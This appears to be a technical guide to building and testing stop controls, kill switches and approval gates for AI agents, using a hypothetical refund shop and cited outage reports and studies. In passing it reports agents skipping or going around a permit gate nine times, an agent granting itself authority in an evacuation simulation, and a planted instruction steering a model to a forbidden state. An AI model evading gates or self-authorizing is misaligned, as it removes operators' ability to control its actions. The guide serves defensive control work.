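In November and December 2025, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to repair two outages. The November outage also locked out customers who weren't already logged in, so they couldn't change their settings, because the dashboard's login page relied on a Cloudflare product that tells people from bots, and that product had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practiced using them in a drill on April 7, 2026.

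The London data center had a similar problem. When its generators didn't start, staff tried to switch to another power supply by remote control, but the controllers blocked the switch because of the same misleading voltage reading. An override can't correct for a faulty sensor if it relies on that sensor's reading.

For the shop, the simplest override is to have a manager issue refunds by hand on the payment service's website, with a separate login and a daily limit. The manager needs the payment service's log to see whether the agent has already refunded an order, so that log matters more than the gate's own. Each use of the override should alert a second person. The agent should be able to request an override only through the ordinary staff queue, because otherwise a persuasive message could be enough to get one.

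### A gate that locked out its own repair

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate meant to slow down the AI agents that write code for Zabriskie, an app with live chat for concerts. Every code change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to proof that the tests had passed.

One evening in April, during a concert, every page of the app went blank. An agent had added an animation with all the required paperwork, but the tests checked only the loading screen. Undoing the change through the normal route would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the gate and the tests, so Meiklejohn bypassed them and restored earlier versions directly through the hosting company.

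On another occasion, the gate blocked everyone. Before each upload of code, one step created a new proof file, and the next step refused the upload if any file had changed. The new proof file always counted as a change, so no upload could succeed, including one to repair the gate.

The emergency route existed only because Meiklejohn had direct access to the hosting company. If the agents had held the same access, they could have used it to bypass the gate. A builder therefore needs a repair route that only people can use. It should allow only changes that make the system safer or return it to an earlier state, such as restoring last week's version of the gate. Any stop that staff have set since then must still apply after the restore.

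### How false stops teach people to avoid the gate

Suppose a breaker trips falsely five times a day and catches one real fault a year, so about one stop in 1,800 is real. If a proper check takes a support worker 15 minutes and bypassing the breaker with a shared password takes one, using the password every time saves over 400 hours a year and is the right choice for every stop except the real one. With each false stop, the worker learns to see the breaker as an obstacle, and the habit of bypassing it grows stronger before the real fault occurs.

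The bypass, such as a shared password or a setting that turns the check off, also tends to stay in place after somebody fixes the breaker, and an agent may find it.

There is little evidence that false stops lead agents to bypass their gates. Meiklejohn's agents skipped, broke or went around the permit gate nine times, but early versions of the gate were optional, so false stops weren't the main reason. The best example in finance is the Citigroup trader who dismissed the warning about an oversized basket along with many other warnings.

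The shop can watch for the habit by counting overrides for each check. If staff lift 95% of a breaker's stops, the threshold is probably wrong. The official override should also be quicker than any unofficial one, which may mean letting a support worker release a single $40 refund without calling a manager. It helps if the gate shows one message when a refund breaks a rule and another when it can't reach the order records. If the message is the same, staff who learn to ignore it during a week of network trouble will also ignore it when a refund breaks a rule.

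### Choosing for each action

The shop can choose these defaults in advance by asking, for each action, whether the shop can undo it, how much harm an hour's delay would do, and how much harm one wrong action could do.

If an action's worst result is small or easy to reverse, the action can go ahead unchecked at a limited rate. If the worst result is serious and the delay isn't, the gate should refuse. The decision is difficult when both could be serious, as with a safety warning to customers. For these actions, the shop has to prepare a narrow version that is safe to send without the usual checks, or pay someone to be on call.

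Any action allowed while the stop record is unreachable may go ahead despite a stop. For that reason, the table lists as allowed only actions that can do little harm.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Harm from an hour's delay | Cost of one wrong action | What the gate does when it can't complete its checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the current customer's order | Nothing to undo | The customer gets no answer | Very small | Allows it at a reduced rate |
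| Look up another customer's order | No, once someone has seen it | Usually none | A breach of privacy | Refuses |
| Send the fixed message that a person will reply | No | The customer feels ignored | Very small | Allows it once per conversation |
| Send an email that the model wrote | No | Usually small | Possibly large | Holds it for a person |
| Send a safety warning | Only by a correction | Possible injury | Needless alarm | Sends wording that staff approved in advance, to a list they approved, and alerts them |
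| Refund up to $40 | Seldom | Small | $40 | Pays from the local reserve if only the ledger is down, and otherwise queues it for a person |
| Refund more than $40 | Seldom | Small, except for a customer in hardship | Up to the price of the order | Refuses and queues it for a person |

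## Testing the stops and judging them fit for use

The code that handles a lost connection or a damaged record may run for only a few minutes a year. A bug in it can stay hidden until the shop needs that code, as a bug in Cloudflare's killswitch did for years. Error handling therefore deserves more testing than code that runs every day.

### Where serious failures start

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines. It classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or their data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

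| Problem in the error handling | Share of the 48 | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | A code review or a simple checking program |
| It shut everything down on too wide a range of errors | 8% | The same |
| It was unfinished, with a "TODO" note | 2% | The same |
| It was wrong every time it ran | 23% | Any test that ran it once |
| It had a complex bug | 34% | Hard to find in advance |
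| None, because the cause was elsewhere | 8% | Not applicable |

Simple tests or reviews would have caught the first four kinds, which make up 58% of the catastrophic failures. The most common mistake, logging an error and carrying on, also makes a check in a gate fail open.

None of the five systems ran AI agents. The sample also came from bug reports, so it leaves out errors that the software handled correctly. The percentages may not hold for a gate, but a gate has few error handlers, and each one takes little effort to test.

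### Feeding each check a bad state

A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself. For the gate, it replaces a good record with each of the faults listed earlier, such as a missing key or an old timestamp, and requires a refusal:

```
for check in [stop, breaker, cap, rules, judge]:
    for fault in faults_for(check):
        make_everything_healthy()
        expect gate(new_refund()) == ALLOW
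        before = fake_payments.count
        damage(check, fault)
        expect gate(new_refund()) == REFUSE, with check as the reason
        expect fake_payments.count == before
```

The line that expects ALLOW is there because a gate that refused everything would pass all the other tests. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark of kill switches for web-browsing agents, also runs each switch on 250 harmless tasks for the same reason.

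The test also has to compare the reason for the refusal with the expected one, because the gate ends at the first refusal. If an earlier test left the stop record damaged, the stop would refuse the refund and a faulty cap would appear to work. If the shop has chosen to allow an action during a fault, such as sending the fixed message that a person will reply, the test should check that the action is allowed.

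Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to an input that reaches it. Random faults seldom produce the combinations that trigger some handlers. A coverage tool, which lists the lines of code that ran during the tests, shows which handlers the tests missed.

### Breaking the running gate

Unit tests use an imitation of the store, and a real store can fail in ways the imitation doesn't. Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault in a running system. The shop can do this on a copy of the gate, connected to a test version of the payment service, while test agents keep proposing refunds.

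| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead store | End the store's process | Refusals until the store returns | The gate keeps using an old "run" |
| Slow store | Delay every answer by five seconds | A refusal after 200 ms | The time limit covers only making the connection |
| Truncated file | Cut the stop record in half | A refusal and a latch | The parser fills the gaps with default values |
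| Old backup | Make a backup, press the stop, restore the backup | A refusal and a latch | The old "run" replaces the new "stop" |
| Crash | End the gate just after it sends a payment | One payment, and a person or program checks its outcome | The restarted gate pays again |

Testing faults one at a time isn't enough. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, 77% of the failures took at least two events to trigger, and the order of events usually mattered. More than half of the failures involved starting a service.

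Suppose the shop restores the old backup and then restarts the gate. If the gate kept the highest generation number only in memory, the restart erases it. The helper program refreshes the restored "run" record, which then passes every test of age and format, so refunds resume although nobody has reset the stop. Testing one fault at a time would miss this failure, because the gate handles a restore or a restart correctly when only one of them happens. The five faults in the table make 20 ordered pairs, few enough to test them all.

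Each test also needs proof that the fault happened. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into agents' tools, and two faults that depended on the agent calling a particular tool occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. If the shop counted trials without the fault as passes, its gate would look safer than it is.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into a program that carries out agents' actions and counted the effects in the target system's database, separately from the program's log. When the agent lacked valid authority, a fail-open version acted in all 100 trials and a fail-closed version in none. After crashes and repeated requests, the simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version never did.

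Xu then switched off only the step that queries the target after a crash to find out what happened. No action took effect twice, but in all 100 crashes that followed an effect, the program couldn't determine whether the action had happened. This version would have passed a test that checked only for double payments. The shop's crash test should therefore also compare the order record with the payment service's log.

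Refusing invalid authority didn't measurably slow the program. The full version, which saves records at each stage, ran at about one-seventh the speed of the fail-open version. Even so, it handled three actions a second on the slower of two machines, and the shop needs only one every 43 seconds. When Xu made evidence saves fail, 75 of 100 actions ended unresolved, so this kind of strictness creates work for staff. The results come from one author's tests of one program on 24 constructed cases, and nobody has peer-reviewed them.

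The test system in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) can also simulate a fault by overriding the verdict of a guardrail, a check on what an agent may do. The shop could likewise make its model judge approve everything, then confirm that the policy rules still block a forbidden refund.

### Pressing the stop under load

In a live drill, the shop triggers the real stop while agents are busy. It counts the effects recorded by the payment service and the mail provider, because the agent's own log may be wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, interrupted a 30-second command in a program that runs agents. In all three attempts, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion.

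Suppose 20 test agents are issuing small refunds to the shop's own cards when a staff member presses the refund stop at 22:00. The figures below are invented.

| Where the shop looks | Refunds after the press | Time from press to last refund |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' log | 0 | None recorded |
| The payment service's log, a minute later | 4 | 12 seconds |
| The payment service's log, the next morning | 5 | 5 hours |

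Three refunds were already in progress when the stop was pressed, and a forgotten worker thread sent the fourth. The nightly payment job sent the fifth, for an order that an agent had marked "refund due" before the press. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires a stop to end both work that a service has already accepted and anything the agent's subagents or triggers start later. The shop should keep watching until every queue has emptied and every scheduled job has run once.

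The tests and drills produce four measures:

- **Time from press to last effect**, by the receiving system's clock. The shop should note that clock's time just before the press, since its own clock may differ by several seconds.
- **Effects after the press**, in number and in money.
- **False refusals**, the share of legitimate actions that the gate refuses when no stop is on.
- **Share of paths covered**, the number of listed paths on which a test has tried to cause an effect with the stop on, divided by the number of paths on the list.

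When the stop is pressed also matters. Joshi's procedure presses it at six points: before a request goes to the model, while the reply arrives, while an approval is pending, during a slow hook, during a tool call, and during the wait before a retry. It repeats the approval and slow-hook cases 30 times because their outcome depends on timing. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

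The drill should include synchronous tools, which a later release of the OpenAI Agents SDK still can't cancel, according to *Airlock* (2026). A staff member should also approve a pending refund after the kill switch is pressed, to check that the approval has no effect.

Even a carefully designed gate can miss some of the paths to an action. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built for a simulated medical-evacuation planner. Three of the five tools that could place a patient's record somewhere bypassed the check on where records may go. The researchers discovered each gap through a different accident. They then wrote a test that uses each tool to try to put a record somewhere forbidden. The shop can likewise try one refund through every path on its list.

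These drills measure the delay after someone presses the stop. The shop can also measure how long the staff on duty take to notice a runaway loop and decide to press the stop, by occasionally starting a harmless one without warning them.

### The reset drill

To check that a reset doesn't release the backlog, the shop can leave the stop on, with 100 test refunds in the queue and a few approvals pending, and go through these steps while watching the payment log:

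1. Restart the gate. The stop should stay on.
2. Try to reset the stop with the agent's credentials, then with a support worker's. Both attempts should fail.
3. Reset it with the manager's login. No refund should go out.
4. Approve a refund that was pending before the stop. The gate should refuse it.
5. Start one agent with a separate command. Only its new refunds should go out.

The second step should also cover indirect routes. In the evacuation simulation, the agent had tools for granting authority, so it could authorize itself to release a patient's record. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who granted each authority and ignoring any that the agent had granted.

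### What false refusals cost

Kekatos and colleagues also measured how often their gate refused calls. They ran the planner with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, 12 times in each of four conditions. With a malicious instruction planted in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in six of 12 runs without the gate and in none with it. The gate refused more calls in harmless runs, which had no planted instruction, than in runs with one (an average of 4.6 per run against 2.4), although 12 runs per condition are too few to measure the difference precisely.

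An agent may still complete its task after a call is refused, by finding a permitted alternative. In 400 further runs with a fixed program instead of a model, the gate cut violations from 77% to zero, and completed deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. The 60 missing deliveries had no permitted destination, so those refusals were correct. The gate typically added two tool calls and one round of planning.

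A less capable gate, which checked each call without any record of earlier ones, did worse on both counts. It refused three of nine harmless sequences and missed six of nine attacks.

Their full gate refused none of the nine harmless sequences, but it had a serious bug. When the researchers generated random variations, the gate refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a data channel because it looked up the authority for them under the wrong name. The handwritten data-channel attack included no authority, so it couldn't reveal the mistake.

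The shop can look for such bugs by replaying a month of legitimate refunds through a copy of the gate that can't pay anyone. At 2,000 refunds a day, a 1% false-refusal rate would affect 20 customers.

### What 300 clean drills prove

If a stop fails independently with probability *p* in each drill, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a stop that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 drills without a failure is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. So 300 drills without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

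| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate they rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | Above 39% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

For more than about 30 drills, dividing three by the number of drills gives nearly the same limit. A single failure in 300 drills raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the shop then has to find the bug that caused it.

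The limit applies only to the conditions in which the drills were run. If the shop presses the stop 300 times on quiet afternoons with a healthy store, it learns nothing about whether the stop works during an outage. It would do better to press the stop 30 times in each of ten conditions. Those drills would still support the 1% limit for an equal mix of the ten, but only a 9.5% limit for any one of them.

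Repeating the same case can also make a test look larger than it is. Xu recorded no false refusals in 1,000 clean trials of the full version, but those trials reused six cases. If a case always gives the same result, the 1,000 trials amount to six, which is only enough to rule out false-refusal rates above 39%.

### Three checks that read one store

Suppose the stop, the breaker and the cap are each meant to block the same runaway loop, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01³). But if all three read the same store, one fault there can make them all fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

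Say that a tenth of each check's failures come from the shared store. The chance that all three fail is then

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The first term is the shared fault, and the second is the chance that the three fail separately.

| Part of each check's 1% that comes from the store | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | About 1 in 200 |
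| All of it | 1 in 100 |

A fourth check that reads the same store would hardly change the second row. Drills would probably miss the problem too, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 presses has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 presses.

The main danger is a store that returns wrong data in the right format. Checks that fail closed will all block the agent if the store is down, but they can pass on wrong data. Restoring an old backup, for example, might bring back a "run" record, a closed breaker and yesterday's nearly unused budget all at once.

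Yuan and colleagues describe a similar failure in HDFS, a file system that keeps several copies of each block of data. One client computer with faulty memory read the copies and reported each of them as damaged. The system accepted the reports without checking the copies and marked the blocks as lost for everyone. Keeping the copies on separate machines did not prevent this, because all the reports came from the same faulty computer.

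Checks can also share a code library, a clock, a network route or an administrator's login. To find these shared components, the shop can corrupt one component at a time and record which checks give a wrong answer. At least one limit, such as a daily maximum that the payment service enforces on the agent's key, should depend on none of the gate's components.

### The acceptance list

Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to the program from the stop test. Eleven items held, 14 did not and five went untested. For 22 of the items, the central requirement had passed a test at some point, so an earlier pass on one part of an item is weak evidence that the whole item holds. Joshi had built the program and was the only scorer.

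Someone other than the builder should judge the shop's gate and rerun a sample of the tests. The shop should set its limits before the drills and count an untested item as failed.

| What the reviewer has to accept | Evidence that would satisfy the reviewer |
|---|---|
| The shop knows every path to an effect | A dated list of paths and credentials, and a month of payment logs in which every refund matches a release or a staff member's action |
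| The stop covers every path | One attempt on each path with the stop on, and the receiving system's log showing that nothing arrived |
| Each check handles bad state as the shop intended | Test results for every check and fault, with the reason for each refusal and a healthy case that passed |
| The error handlers work | A coverage report showing that every line in them ran, and the results of the tests that ran them |
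| The running gate survives faults, alone and in pairs | For each test, proof that the fault occurred, the gate's answer and the effects at the receiving system |
| The stop is fast enough | Raw payment and email logs from drills under load, with the time to the last effect and the number of effects after the press |
| The agent can't lift or change a control | Failed attempts with the agent's own credentials on every record, setting and approval tool |
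| A reset starts nothing by itself | Payment logs from a reset drill with a full queue and old approvals |
| False refusals are tolerable | The number of honest refunds replayed, the number refused and the upper limit on the true rate |
| The worst loss is affordable | A calculation from the caps and the measured stopping time, signed by the person responsible for the money |
| One fault can't defeat every control | A list of what each check depends on, the results of corrupting each shared component, and a test of the limit outside the gate |
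| The results still apply | The versions of the model, framework, tools and gate in each test, and a rule that a change to any of them requires new tests |
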